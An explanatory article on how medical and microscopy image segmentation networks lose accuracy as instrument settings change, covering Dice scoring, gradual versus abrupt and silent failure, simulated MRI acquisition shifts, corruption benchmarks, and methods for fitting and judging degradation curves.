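# How image segmentation networks lose accuracy when measurement conditions change: gradual and sudden failure

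## What segmentation networks do, and what it means for them to fail gradually or suddenly

Image segmentation assigns a class label to every pixel of an image. Radiologists do this by hand when they outline a tumour on a brain scan, as do biologists when they trace cell membranes in an electron micrograph. The outline allows measurements that a finding of "tumour present" does not. *Medical Image Segmentation Methods* (Sabanci, Aslan and Aslan, 2026) mentions tumour volume, which doctors track during treatment, and the border with healthy tissue, which radiotherapy planning must take into account.

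Neural networks now do much of this work. They learn from images that people have outlined, and those images reflect the settings of the instruments that took them. When a microscopist refocuses or a hospital buys a new scanner, the network's outlines can get worse. This can happen gradually or nearly all at once, and the two kinds of failure call for different precautions.

### From image to mask

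In *U-Net*, Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) trained a network on thirty electron micrographs of a fruit fly larva's nerve cord. Each image is a grid of 512 by 512 grey values. The finished output, called a segmentation mask, is a grid of the same size that labels each pixel "cell" or "membrane". A dark pixel may belong to a membrane or to a structure inside a cell, so the network must use the surrounding pixels to label it correctly.

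The U-Net, which remains the standard starting point for such networks, first gathers context from around each pixel and then recovers exact positions. Its downsampling path repeatedly applies small filters (3×3 convolutions), sets negative results to zero (ReLU) and keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block. Each round halves the width and height of the grid, so later filters cover a wider area of the image at coarser resolution. It also doubles the number of channels, the parallel maps of filter responses. The upsampling path then enlarges the grid level by level. Downsampling loses exact positions, so skip connections copy the maps from each level of the downsampling path to the matching level of the upsampling path, where further filters combine fine position with wide context. The last layer produces one number per class at every pixel.

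The 2015 design had no normalisation layers, but many later versions do. These layers subtract a mean from the values in each channel and divide by a standard deviation, which makes training more stable. Batch normalisation ordinarily uses averages stored from the training images, so if a change in instrument settings makes a scan unusually bright, the values passed to later layers may not be centred on zero. Instance normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation from the current image, which removes part of the offset.

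### Scoring the mask

The softmax function turns the class numbers a₁, a₂, … at a pixel into probabilities, p_k = exp(a_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j), and the most probable class becomes the pixel's label in the mask. Cross-entropy loss, the usual training measure, is −log p for the correct class, averaged over the pixels. The loss at a pixel is 0.11 when the correct class has probability 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01, so confident mistakes dominate the total. Ronneberger and colleagues also gave extra weight to the narrow gaps between touching cells, which would otherwise have had little effect on training.

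People who use masks mostly judge them by overlap. The Dice score compares the predicted mask with a reference mask, usually one drawn by an expert:

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of object pixels that both masks contain, FP the number that only the prediction contains, and FN the number that only the reference contains. Suppose a tumour covers 100 pixels in the reference, and the network marks 90 pixels, of which 80 lie inside the tumour. Then TP = 80, FP = 10, FN = 20, and Dice = 160/190 = 0.84. Intersection-over-union (IoU) divides the shared pixels by all pixels that either mask contains, which gives 80/110 = 0.73. IoU equals Dice / (2 − Dice), so for a single mask, the prediction with the higher Dice also has the higher IoU.

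Neither score counts the background that both masks leave empty. In an image of 10,000 pixels, the example has 30 wrong pixels, so 99.7% of its labels are correct, but almost any tumour mask would look accurate by that measure. Ignoring the shared background makes both scores sensitive to object size. Missing five pixels lowers the Dice score from 1 to 0.997 for a 1,000-pixel organ, and to 0.67 for a ten-pixel lesion.

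Dice and cross-entropy can also change differently as conditions worsen. In a two-class problem, the probability assigned to the correct class can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing any predicted labels, while cross-entropy rises. A pixel's label changes when that probability falls below 0.5. If many pixels approach 0.5 together, Dice can hold steady and then drop, even though cross-entropy rises smoothly throughout.

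### Three kinds of shift

A network that outlines white matter lesions, patches of damaged brain tissue typical of multiple sclerosis, may have a lower Dice score at a new hospital than at the one where it was trained. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to separate three possible causes: the new hospital may have a different scanner, its patients may be of different ages, and its radiologists may draw lesions differently, for example by including a faint rim that radiologists elsewhere leave out. All three may change at once.

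In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) describe a chain in which a patient's anatomy Z gives rise to an image X, and an annotator looks at X and draws a mask Y.

- Population shift changes which anatomies occur, P(Z).
- Acquisition shift changes how a given anatomy appears in the image, P(X|Z).
- Annotation shift changes which mask a given image receives, P(Y|X).

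The faint rim shows why the distinction matters. If a lesion covers 100 pixels by the old hospital's convention and 130 by the new one's, a network that reproduces the old convention perfectly now scores 200/230 = 0.87, although neither the image nor the network's mask has changed. Adjusting the scanner would not recover the missing 0.13. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for annotation shift other than recalibrating the labels or redrawing some of them. They are more hopeful about population shift, where a network still works as long as its training data cover the variety of the new patients.

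Gordaliza and colleagues tried to measure how much of the loss comes from acquisition and how much from annotation, using data from 53 multiple sclerosis patients, four imaging centres and seven annotators. They estimated how much Dice the network would lose if only one factor changed, averaging over the orders in which the changes could occur (Shapley values). When they trained on one annotator's masks and tested on another's, they attributed a loss of 7.4% to annotation and 1.6% to acquisition. When they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth, they attributed 6.5% to acquisition and 2.6% to annotation. These percentages are rough, because the spread around each average is larger than the average itself and the method has not yet been tested on synthetic data with known answers. As one would expect, annotation accounted for more of the loss when the annotator changed, and acquisition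 for more when the centre changed. The results also suggest that the scanner is not responsible for every loss at a new site.

The location of the errors may also help identify their cause. Annotators tend to disagree at the edges of objects, whereas intensity drift or reconstruction noise affects the image more widely. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026) bases a correction method on this difference.

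### The settings that move

The image of a thin specimen in an electron microscope, or of a patient in a scanner, can change in the following ways even when the specimen or patient stays the same.

| Instrument | Setting | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | Defocus | Strengthens some sizes of detail, suppresses others, and can reverse dark and bright |
| | Astigmatism and coma | Distort fine detail differently in different directions |
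| | Spherical aberration | Alters, together with defocus, which fine detail comes through |
| | Electron dose | A lower dose gives a noisier image |
| MRI | Field strength | Changes the noise level and the contrast between tissues |
| | Pulse sequence | Changes which tissues appear bright and which dark |
| | Gadolinium contrast agent | Brightens blood vessels and some lesions |
| | Receiver coil and field uniformity | Add a slow brightness drift across the image, the bias field |
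| CT | Slice thickness and spacing | Thick slices blur small structures together; wide gaps can miss them |
| | X-ray dose | A lower dose gives a noisier image |
| | Reconstruction filter | A sharp filter keeps edges and noise, a smooth one softens both |
| Slide scanner | Staining | Changes colour and its intensity |
| | Illumination | Changes brightness and colour balance |
| | Focus | Blurs cell borders |
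| | Compression | Removes fine texture and adds block patterns |

A change in staining counts as a change in measurement conditions, even though staining happens before the slide reaches the scanner, because the underlying tissue is the same. Defocus in an electron microscope is deliberate, unlike the blur in a badly focused photograph, because a lens with no defocus and no aberration transmits almost nothing from a thin specimen of the kind modelled in *Contrast transfer functions help quantify neural network out-of-distribution generalization in HRTEM* (Rangel DaCosta and Scott, 2025). The amount of defocus is hard to measure precisely and varies between operators.

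These differences are large in ordinary data. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (González, Gotkowski and colleagues, 2022) used three collections of chest CT with average slice spacings of 4.8, 8.0 and 1.0 millimetres. *DBSegment* (Baniasadi, Petersen and colleagues, 2022) used fourteen collections of brain MRI from three manufacturers' scanners at two field strengths. Some of the clinical collections include scans made with gadolinium, a contrast agent, but none of the research collections do. A network trained on the research scans and tested on these clinical ones would therefore encounter both the contrast agent and a more clinical mix of patients, and a single test score could not separate their effects.

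How severe a change looks is a poor guide to how much accuracy a network loses. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a network for microscopy images lost little accuracy under blur, noise and JPEG compression but more under strong changes of contrast, brightness and stain colour. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) tested two U-Nets on synthetic brain tumour images and also found contrast changes the most damaging, but noise came second and brightness changes did little harm.

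### Graceful, abrupt and silent failure

Data from the conditions of the training set are in-distribution, and data from other conditions are out-of-distribution. *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, by Farquhar and Gal, distinguishes four meanings of the second term. Networks do not always fail on out-of-distribution data. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), they segmented some out-of-distribution scans well. They also failed outright on some in-distribution scans, although the median Dice scores on in-distribution scans were around 0.9.

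A degradation curve plots segmentation quality against an instrument setting or the size of the shift. Imagine two networks that both score 0.90 at the training setting and 0.60 after twenty equal steps away from it. The first loses 0.015 at every step. This gradual, predictable decline as the shift grows is graceful failure. The second still scores 0.89 after fourteen steps, then falls to 0.60 at the fifteenth. This collapse over a small change in the setting is abrupt failure. A test at the twentieth step alone could not distinguish the two networks.

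Abruptness is therefore a property of the curve's shape. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) measures it with an index that is higher the more the accuracy curve resembles a threshold. The measurements cover 285 pairings of a visual system, biological or artificial, with an image-distortion experiment.

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, use "silent failure" to mean a wrong prediction with a high confidence score. They studied networks that label whole images; for segmentation, the equivalent is a poor mask reported with high confidence. González and colleagues describe this behaviour in lung CT, where it is a particular problem because Covid-19 lesions are scattered and an inexperienced radiologist may not notice that the mask is wrong.

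Softmax can easily produce such confidence. With two classes and activations of 2 and 0, it gives the first class a probability of 0.88. Doubling both activations, as a rise in image contrast might roughly do, raises the probability to 0.98, although the evidence for the label is no better. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) cites a related result that the outputs of fully connected ReLU networks tend to continue in a straight line outside the training range and so become extreme. Training rewards well-placed confidence only on the training images, not on images from settings it never included.

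How suddenly a network loses accuracy and whether its confidence drops can vary separately. A network may lose 0.015 of Dice per step while its average confidence stays at 0.97, so the failure is gradual but doesn't show in its confidence. Another may collapse at the fifteenth step as its probabilities fall towards 0.5, which makes the sudden failure easy to notice. The worst case is a sudden collapse with undiminished confidence, because detecting it requires monitoring more than the network's probabilities.

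Earlier writers used "graceful degradation" more broadly. In engineering it described a system that keeps working as well as it can when some of its parts break. Dymond (2021), in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, applied the term to machine learning, defining it as optimising the drop in a model's performance as its data move further from the training distribution. This definition makes it a design goal, which a model can pursue in many ways, such as flagging its own uncertainty, falling back on a coarser label, or retraining on the new data. Dymond is concerned less with the errors themselves than with the model's confidence in them. Ziomek and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for predictions that move gradually towards a fallback chosen in advance as the input becomes more unusual. The glossary of *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* comes closest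 to simply describing the curve, defining graceful degradation as getting worse only slowly or marginally, the opposite of brittleness. A network that degrades gracefully in this descriptive sense can still be confident in its wrong predictions.

### Why the shape matters in practice

Suppose a laboratory needs a Dice score of at least 0.80. The gradual network in the example scores 0.90 at the training setting and 0.75 ten steps away. A straight line between those scores correctly places the limit between the sixth and seventh steps. The laboratory can therefore plan for the loss, either by keeping the instrument within six steps or by accepting a known error beyond them. The other network scores 0.90 and about 0.89 on the same two tests. A straight line through those scores stays at or above 0.80 for a hundred steps, but the network's accuracy collapses at the fifteenth.

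Tests on in-distribution data cannot show whether a network will fail gradually or suddenly, and according to *MS-DKC* (2026), segmentation studies often run only those tests. In electron microscopy, Rangel DaCosta and Scott trained over 12,000 networks on simulated images and found that performance worsened smoothly and predictably as imaging conditions moved away from the training data. This gives some reason for optimism, but a user who has not established that a particular network behaves this way has to check for a sudden drop before relying on its masks, using test images whose conditions are spaced closely enough not to miss one.

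## Making test images at controlled measurement settings

To plot a degradation curve, a tester needs images that differ only in one instrument setting, with a reference mask for each. Ordinary archives rarely contain such images, because the patients usually differ too. A tester can calculate the images from the physics of the instrument, distort existing images with general-purpose filters, or image the same objects again. The first two methods take little work, and the old reference mask stays valid because nothing in the image moves. Imaging again takes more work but gives real images.

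### Simulating the instrument

Simulation requires an equation that links the setting to the image. Rangel DaCosta and Scott simulated their micrographs with such equations for electron microscopes. *Simulation of acquisition shifts in T2 weighted fluid-attenuated inversion recovery magnetic resonance images* (Posselt, Avci and colleagues, 2024) used one for MRI to test networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on FLAIR scans. FLAIR is a type of MRI that darkens the fluid around the brain so that lesions stand out.

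In a FLAIR scan, the scanner inverts the magnetisation of the tissue and lets it recover for the inversion time TI. It then produces a signal, reads it after the echo time TE, and starts again after the repetition time TR. Each tissue has a recovery time T1 and a fading time T2. For a tissue of proton density ρ, the signal is

s = ρ · [1 − 2·exp(−TI/T1) + exp(−(TR − TE_last)/T1)] · exp(−TE/T2)

The term in brackets describes the recovery, and the last factor describes the fading. TE_last is the time of the last echo in each repetition, and it has little effect when TR is long. Radiographers choose TI so that the bracketed term is close to zero for cerebrospinal fluid, which makes the fluid dark.

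In healthy volunteers, Posselt and colleagues measured a T1 of 999 ms and a T2 of 94 ms for white matter. With ρ = 1, TR = 9,000 ms and TI = 2,900 ms, the bracket is 0.89. At an echo time of 84 ms, the fading factor is exp(−84/94) = 0.41, so the signal is 0.36. At 150 ms, the factor is 0.20 and the signal halves to 0.18. A lesion with the same T1 but a T2 of 150 ms would have a signal of 0.51 at the short echo time and 0.33 at the long one, making it 40% brighter than white matter at 84 ms and 81% brighter at 150 ms. Shortening the echo time therefore brightens the whole image but makes lesions stand out less.

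The equation alone would produce flat patches of grey. To keep a real patient's anatomy, Posselt and colleagues describe each voxel of a real scan as

S = κ · (Σ PV_t · s_t + S_tex)

Here PV_t is the fraction of the voxel that tissue t fills, s_t is that tissue's signal, and κ is the unknown factor by which the scanner scales its stored values. S_tex, the texture, is everything that the tissue signals leave out, such as noise. The conversion to new settings has five steps:

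1. Find the tissue fractions. A segmentation network labels the normal tissues and experts' masks supply the lesions. A second, T1-weighted scan helps to divide up the voxels at tissue borders.
2. Estimate T1 and T2 by adjusting them until the calculated contrast between each tissue and white matter matches the real scan. Contrast here means the difference of two signals divided by their sum, so κ cancels out.
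3. Calculate κ from voxels that contain a single tissue, on the assumption that texture averages zero there.
4. Subtract the calculated tissue signals from the real scan, which leaves the texture.
5. Recalculate the tissue signals for the new TE and TI, add the texture back, and multiply by κ.

Suppose a voxel at the edge of the lesion above is 70% white matter and 30% lesion, in a scan with an echo time of 84 ms. Its calculated signal is 0.408. If its measured signal is 0.420 after division by κ, the texture is the difference, 0.012. At 150 ms the calculated signal falls to 0.225, and adding the same texture gives the simulated voxel a value of 0.237.

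To check the method, Posselt and colleagues scanned ten healthy volunteers at five settings. They used the scan at the central setting (TE = 112 ms, TI = 2,500 ms) to simulate the other four, then compared the average signals in the simulated and real scans.

| TE (ms) | TI (ms) | Error in white matter | Error in grey matter | Error in cerebrospinal fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2,900 | 18 ± 6% | 7 ± 3% | 75 ± 30% |
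| 150 | 2,200 | 19 ± 6% | 9 ± 7% | 36 ± 9% |
| 84 | 2,900 | 13 ± 6% | 8 ± 6% | 22 ± 13% |
| 84 | 2,200 | 12 ± 6% | 8 ± 5% | 58 ± 10% |

Errors in T2 probably explain most of the errors in the white matter column. Step 2 gave white matter a T2 of 69 ms, against the measured 94 ms. With the lower value the signal fades too fast, which would make white matter 14% too dark at 150 ms and 11% too bright at 84 ms. Cerebrospinal fluid has a signal close to zero, so a small absolute error becomes a large percentage error. The near-zero signal also makes its T1 and T2 hard to estimate. These images would be unreliable for testing a network that outlines the fluid-filled ventricles.

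The volunteers had no lesions, so the comparison did not check the contrast between lesions and white matter, which a lesion network depends on most. The method also relies on texture averaging to zero, but this fails when an uneven magnetic field or receiver coil brightens one side of the image. It also cannot account for contrast changes that some scanners make without recording them in the image file, for instance by using specially shaped radio pulses.

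### A stress test of two lesion networks

For the stress test, Posselt and colleagues used scans of 20 patients, taken at an echo time (TE) of 140 ms and an inversion time (TI) of 2,800 ms. From these they simulated scans at every combination of seven echo times and seven inversion times, setting T1 and T2 to random values within a realistic range to imitate variation between patients. They tested two networks trained on five other collections of scans: nnU-Net (a U-Net that configures itself for its data) and SegResNet (a related design). They scored the networks by lesion F1, which has the same formula as Dice.

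On the original scans, nnU-Net averaged 0.61 and SegResNet 0.44. Simulated copies with the original settings changed these scores only in the fourth decimal place. This agreement is weak evidence of the simulation's accuracy at other settings, because at the original settings the texture supplies whatever the tissue signals leave out.

They then fitted a quadratic function of the two times to the 49 average scores, with these coefficients (times in milliseconds):

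| Term | nnU-Net | SegResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.95 | −2.57 |
| TE | 2.24 × 10⁻² | 2.14 × 10⁻² |
| TI | 9.42 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.25 × 10⁻⁴ |
| TE² | −6.48 × 10⁻⁵ | −5.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| TI² | −7.59 × 10⁻⁸ | −5.37 × 10⁻⁸ |
| TE·TI | −8.14 × 10⁻⁷ | −2.18 × 10⁻⁶ |

The published formula also has a (TE·TI)² term, but the paper lists no coefficient for it. The fit accounts for 98% of the variation in nnU-Net's scores (R² = 0.982) and 99% in SegResNet's (R² = 0.991).

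For nnU-Net, the listed terms give 0.64 at the original settings, slightly above the measured 0.61. Shortening only the echo time, to 84 ms, lowers this to 0.33, and shortening only the inversion time, to 2,200 ms, lowers it to 0.37. Making both changes lowers it to 0.03, so the network finds almost none of the lesions. Posselt and colleagues attribute the decline to weaker contrast between lesions and white matter than the training scans generally had. They note that real protocols do not necessarily combine the two extremes.

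They also conclude from the coefficients that echo time affects the networks more than inversion time. This is true per millisecond, but the tested inversion times span 700 ms and the echo times only 66 ms. Over the full range of each setting, with the other at its original value, nnU-Net's fitted score changes by 0.33 for echo time and 0.31 for inversion time. A hospital deciding which setting to hold constant should compare the effects over the ranges it uses.

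The close fit suggests that the average score declines gradually, at least when sampled on a grid with steps of 11 ms in echo time and about 117 ms in inversion time. The exact scores remain uncertain because the test used only 20 patients and had no real scans of them at the other settings. The simulation code is not public, so a laboratory that wants to repeat the test must write its own.

### Distorting existing images

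Where no equation is at hand, testers often apply general-purpose distortions, called corruptions, at increasing strength. Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, applied seven of them to brain MRI at five levels each. Four have simple formulas, for an image I with values from 0 to 1:

- Noise replaces I with √((I + σε₁)² + (σε₂)²), where ε₁ and ε₂ are random numbers drawn afresh for every voxel.
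- Blur averages each voxel with its neighbours, using Gaussian weights of width σ voxels.
- A bias field multiplies the image by a gain that is 1 at the centre and falls to about 1 − 0.75λ at the corners.
- Gamma contrast replaces I with I^γ.

These formulas use no information about the scanner, so they are only a proxy for a change in its settings. Gamma, for example, gives all voxels of equal brightness the same new value, so two tissues that look alike still look alike at any γ. It also never makes the darker of two tissues the brighter one. Changing the echo time can make similar tissues distinguishable or reverse which one is brighter, because its effect on each tissue depends on that tissue's T2. Mielcarz and colleagues therefore warn that gamma is not a physical model of a pulse-sequence setting. Gaussian blur is likewise a poor substitute for defocus in an electron microscope, because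 it cannot swap dark and bright as defocus can.

The severity levels have no common unit either. In the study by Mielcarz and colleagues, level 3 means a blur of one voxel, a noise strength of 0.09 or a γ of 0.8, depending on the type of change. They chose the levels by eye, so the same level may not be equally severe for each type. Scales also differ between studies. Bias field strength runs from 0.6 to 1.4 in their study and from 0 to 0.4 in *BrainDINO* (2026), which defines it differently.

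Unevenly spaced levels can make a gradual decline look sudden. The five noise strengths (σ) are 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.15. Suppose a network loses 0.01 of Dice for every 0.01 increase in σ. Plotted by level, its score falls by 0.01 three times and then by 0.05, although the same scores plotted against σ form a straight line. The gamma levels (0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.75 and 2.0) lie on both sides of 1, the value that leaves the image unchanged, so a higher level does not always mean a more severe change.

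*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that segment street scenes on artificially corrupted daytime images and on real images of night, rain, fog and snow. Scores averaged over 15 corruptions correlated fairly well with scores on the real images (0.76). The correlation depended heavily on the condition. It was 0.87 for snow, 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between artificial brightness and real night. Artificial frost predicted scores in real fog better (0.68) than artificial fog did.

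A high correlation means that networks which do well on the artificial images also tend to do well on the real ones, but they may lose different amounts of accuracy on the two sets. A laboratory can therefore use corruptions to choose between networks, but not to find the echo time or dose at which the chosen network becomes unusable. Agnihotri and colleagues also used a single severity level, so their comparison does not show how accuracy declines as severity increases.

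### Imaging the same objects again

*SCORPION* (Ryu, Song and colleagues, 2025) digitised 48 stained tissue slides on five scanners from four manufacturers. It aligned the scans and cut ten regions, each 800 micrometres square, from every slide. This gave 480 regions with one image per scanner, or 2,400 images.

Imaging the same tissue at every setting reveals differences that a mixed collection can hide. When Ryu and colleagues plotted the colour statistics of all the images together, the scanners overlapped so much that they seemed alike. They then plotted how much each image differed from a reference scanner's image of the same region, and all but one of the other scanners separated clearly.

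SCORPION has no reference masks, so its score is the Dice overlap between a network's masks for two scans of the same region. A network trained on images from two of the five scanners averaged 0.85 over the ten pairs of scanners and 0.76 for the worst pair. The score measures agreement rather than accuracy, so a network that labelled every pixel "background" would produce masks that agree perfectly. When Ryu and colleagues rewarded agreement too strongly in training, accuracy fell, which they attributed to trivial but consistent masks.

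MRI studies of volunteers who travel between scanners usually lack expert masks. *CATNUS* (2025), which segments parts of the thalamus, had none for such scans. It reports how much the measured volumes vary between scanners, but a network that makes the same mistake on every scanner would do well on that measure. Some of the variation may also have causes other than the scanner, so the ON-Harmony project, described in *Proceedings for the Inaugural Meeting of the International Society for Tractography* (2026), scanned some volunteers several times on the same machine. Only variation beyond that between these repeat scans counts as an effect of changing the scanner.

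A degradation curve requires repeated images at known values of one setting. Using five different scanners does not provide such values, because scanners have no natural order or distance from one another. Amirian, Bach and colleagues (2025) obtained suitable images for *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* by scanning a phantom, an artificial body printed from a patient's CT scan with iodine ink on paper. A phantom does not age or move, and radiation does not harm it, so they could scan it ten times at each of five doses on 13 scanners. However, the phantom reproduces only one patient's anatomy, and paper is too dense to imitate lung.

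*Contrast-Invariant Self-supervised Segmentation for Quantitative Placental MRI* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to make test images at controlled settings in patients with little extra work. The MRI sequence records eight echo times, from 3.15 to 37.45 ms, in one acquisition, so a single expert mask can serve for all eight images. The labelled training images came from the first echo. An ordinary U-Net had a Dice score of 0.94 at each of the first three echoes, then 0.91, 0.86, 0.80, 0.72 and 0.77. The test set had only 19 slices from five people, so the small rise at the end may be chance, but the scores show a real decline as an actual scanner setting changes.

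| Dataset | Objects | Settings | What the images allow a tester to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCORPION (Ryu and colleagues) | 480 tissue regions | 5 slide scanners | Agreement between masks |
| CT phantom (Amirian and colleagues) | 1 phantom | 13 scanners, 5 doses, 2 or 3 reconstructions per scan | Stability of images and of tissue classification |
| Placental MRI (Zhong and colleagues) | 54 pregnant participants | 8 echo times | Dice against expert masks |
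| ON-Harmony (*Proceedings for the Inaugural Meeting of the International Society for Tractography*) | 20 volunteers | Up to 8 MRI scanners, with repeats | Variation within and between scanners |

Cost limits all such collections, and the survey *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) describes travelling-volunteer studies as expensive and short of participants. An extreme case in *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners* (2026) is a single man scanned on 116 machines. His scans provide a lot of information about scanners but very little about how their effect varies between people.

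### Separating camera, light and scene on the road

A street scene never repeats exactly, so Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, tried to separate the causes of failure by changing the training set and the test set in turn. Their dataset of Indian roads, ISSU, has 3,436 training images, 762 validation images and 980 test images from the same sources. A second test set has 1,140 labelled frames of lower image quality from consumer dashcams. They also trained networks on Cityscapes, a collection of images of tidier European streets. The table gives the IoU, averaged over 19 classes, for three of the methods they tested.

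| Method | Trained on ISSU, standard test | Trained on Cityscapes, standard test | Trained on ISSU, dashcam test | Trained on Cityscapes, dashcam test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| RbA | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| UNO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

RbA loses 0.16 when the training streets change, 0.15 when the test camera changes, and 0.32 when both do. The 0.15 doesn't isolate the effect of the camera, because the dashcams also filmed different scenes. Changing the training streets also adds an annotation shift for networks trained on Cityscapes, because Laskar and colleagues label the drivable ground beside an Indian road as "road".

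The lighting comparison has the same weakness, because the low-light images show different scenes and include rain and fog as well as night. On the standard test, RbA's average precision at finding unfamiliar objects, such as animals or piles of stones, was 0.77 by day and 0.68 in low light. ISSU shows that networks lose accuracy under realistic combinations of changes, but isolating the camera's effect would require mounting both cameras on the same car.

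### Choosing a method and the spacing of settings

If an equation links the setting to the image and the files record the settings, researchers should simulate the whole range, then take a few real images at its ends to check the contrast between the object of interest and its surroundings. Posselt and colleagues could not do this check for lesions. There is rarely a usable equation for a new device or new reconstruction software, so testing these changes requires imaging some of the same objects again, aligning the versions, and transferring one expert mask to all of them. Generic corruptions are best kept for comparing networks and searching for weaknesses, with results plotted against the parameter in the corruption formula instead of a level number. Measuring that parameter on real images, such as the noise in a uniform region at each dose, relates it to the instrument's actual settings.

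The spacing between test settings depends on how precisely the user needs to know where the network stops being good enough. If the score is 0.65 at one echo time and 0.30 at the next, 11 ms away, the drop could lie anywhere in between. A user can start with evenly spaced settings that include both ends of the range, then halve every interval across which the score changes by more than a chosen amount, such as 0.05. Three halvings reduce 11 ms to about 1.4 ms. The starting interval must be narrower than any dip that would matter in use, because halving cannot find a dip that begins and ends between two neighbouring settings.

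A grid with seven values for each of two settings has 49 combinations, and a third setting would make 343. Refining one setting at a time requires fewer combinations. Posselt and colleagues suggest that future tests could use far fewer points because a quadratic function has proved adequate, but this is safe only for a network already known to decline gradually.

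## Measuring the degradation curve and judging its shape

A degradation curve is easy to draw once a tester has images at a series of settings, but it is harder to judge whether the curve shows gradual or abrupt failure. Its shape depends partly on how the tester averages the scores, which measure they use, how far apart the settings are, and how accurate the network was before conditions changed.

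### From scores to a curve

In *Investigation of biases in convolutional neural networks for semantic segmentation*, Güllmar, Jacobsen and colleagues (2022) describe the basic procedure, which is to change the test images systematically, run a trained network on every version, and plot the Dice score against the size of the change. They tested two brain MRI networks, a version of DeepMedic that outlines the cerebellum and TractSeg, which labels 72 bundles of nerve fibres. They changed two properties at a time and drew the scores as a heat map. To vary intensity, for example, they multiplied the voxel values by one of 17 factors from 1/5 to 5 and added one of 17 offsets from −3 to 3, which gave 289 versions of each scan. The map is evenly bright if the network is insensitive to the changes, and has a bright patch that darkens towards the edges if it is sensitive. DeepMedic's maps were darkest,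 and darkened most steeply, when it had been trained without artificially altered images.

The network and the processing of images before they reach it have to stay fixed throughout. Güllmar and colleagues normalised their scans to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If a tester multiplied and shifted a scan's values and the pipeline then normalised the scan again, the normalisation would cancel the change exactly and the map would be flat. A simulated instrument change therefore belongs at the start of the pipeline, where a real one would enter.

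When a corruption involves random noise, the noise pattern for each image and condition should also be the same for every network compared, as *Exact Dice Degradation Envelopes for Label-Free Segmentation Update Selection* (2026) does. A network without random elements then gives the same mask each time, so a jump in one image's curve is a response to that input and not scatter between runs.

The result is a table of scores with one row per image and one column per setting. Plotting each row as a thin line and the mean as a thick one shows whether the images behave alike. Twenty patients at 49 settings provide 980 scores but only twenty independent cases, so the number of scores can make the results look more certain than they are. *Exact Dice Degradation Envelopes* accounts for this by bootstrapping. It draws images at random with replacement, keeps each image's scores together, recalculates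 the averages, and repeats this 2,000 times. The range of the results shows how much the average depends on which images were in the test set.

The last step is to compare a smooth fit, such as a straight line or a quadratic, with one that allows a break. To find the break, the tester tries a jump in each gap between neighbouring settings in turn, fits the scores on either side separately, and keeps the gap that gives the smallest error.

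The two imaginary networks from the first section both fall from 0.90 to 0.60 over twenty steps. A straight line fits the gradual network exactly, with a loss of 0.015 per step. If the abrupt network stays at 0.60 after its collapse, its best-fitting straight line has a similar slope, 0.0175 per step. But that line is 0.15 too low at the fourteenth step and 0.12 too high at the fifteenth. Two constant levels with a jump between those steps come within 0.005 of every one of the abrupt network's scores.

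Real curves can be less clear. In Zhong and colleagues' test on placental MRI, the U-Net's score held at 0.94 for the first three of eight echoes and then declined to 0.72, with a small rise at the end. Three fits, each with three adjustable numbers, give these typical (root-mean-square) errors:

| Fit to the eight scores | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Quadratic in the echo number | 0.029 |
| Two constant levels, with a jump after the fifth echo | 0.032 |
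| Constant up to the third echo, then a straight decline | 0.024 |

The plateau followed by a decline fits best, but eight averages are too few to rule out a jump. More flexible curves need to be tested on images not used for fitting, because extra parameters reduce the error on the fitted images even when they don't reflect a real pattern.

### Averages that hide sudden failures

A smooth fit to average scores, such as the quadratic that Posselt and colleagues fitted to their F1 scores, does not establish that the network fails gradually on each patient. Imagine ten images that all score 0.9 at the training setting. In one case, each image drops straight to 0.1 at its own setting, one image per step. In the other, all ten lose 0.08 at every step. These invented numbers give identical mean curves:

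| Step | Mean in both cases | Spread with sudden drops | Spread with steady declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The spread is the standard deviation across images. At the fifth step, the sudden drops leave five good masks and five useless ones, while the steady declines leave ten mediocre masks. A user who could identify the failures could keep working in the first case, but not in the second. A histogram of the scores at the fifth step would distinguish the two cases, as would a list of the steps at which each image falls below the required score. If the required score is 0.80, the steadily declining images all fail at the second step, while the others fail one at a time from the first step to the tenth.

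The same thing can happen within a single image. If an electron micrograph contains ten particles of equal size and the network misses one more at each step, the image's Dice score declines fairly smoothly, reaching 0.67 when five are missing, even though each particle disappears suddenly. When an image contains many separate objects, the tester can plot the fraction of objects found alongside the Dice score.

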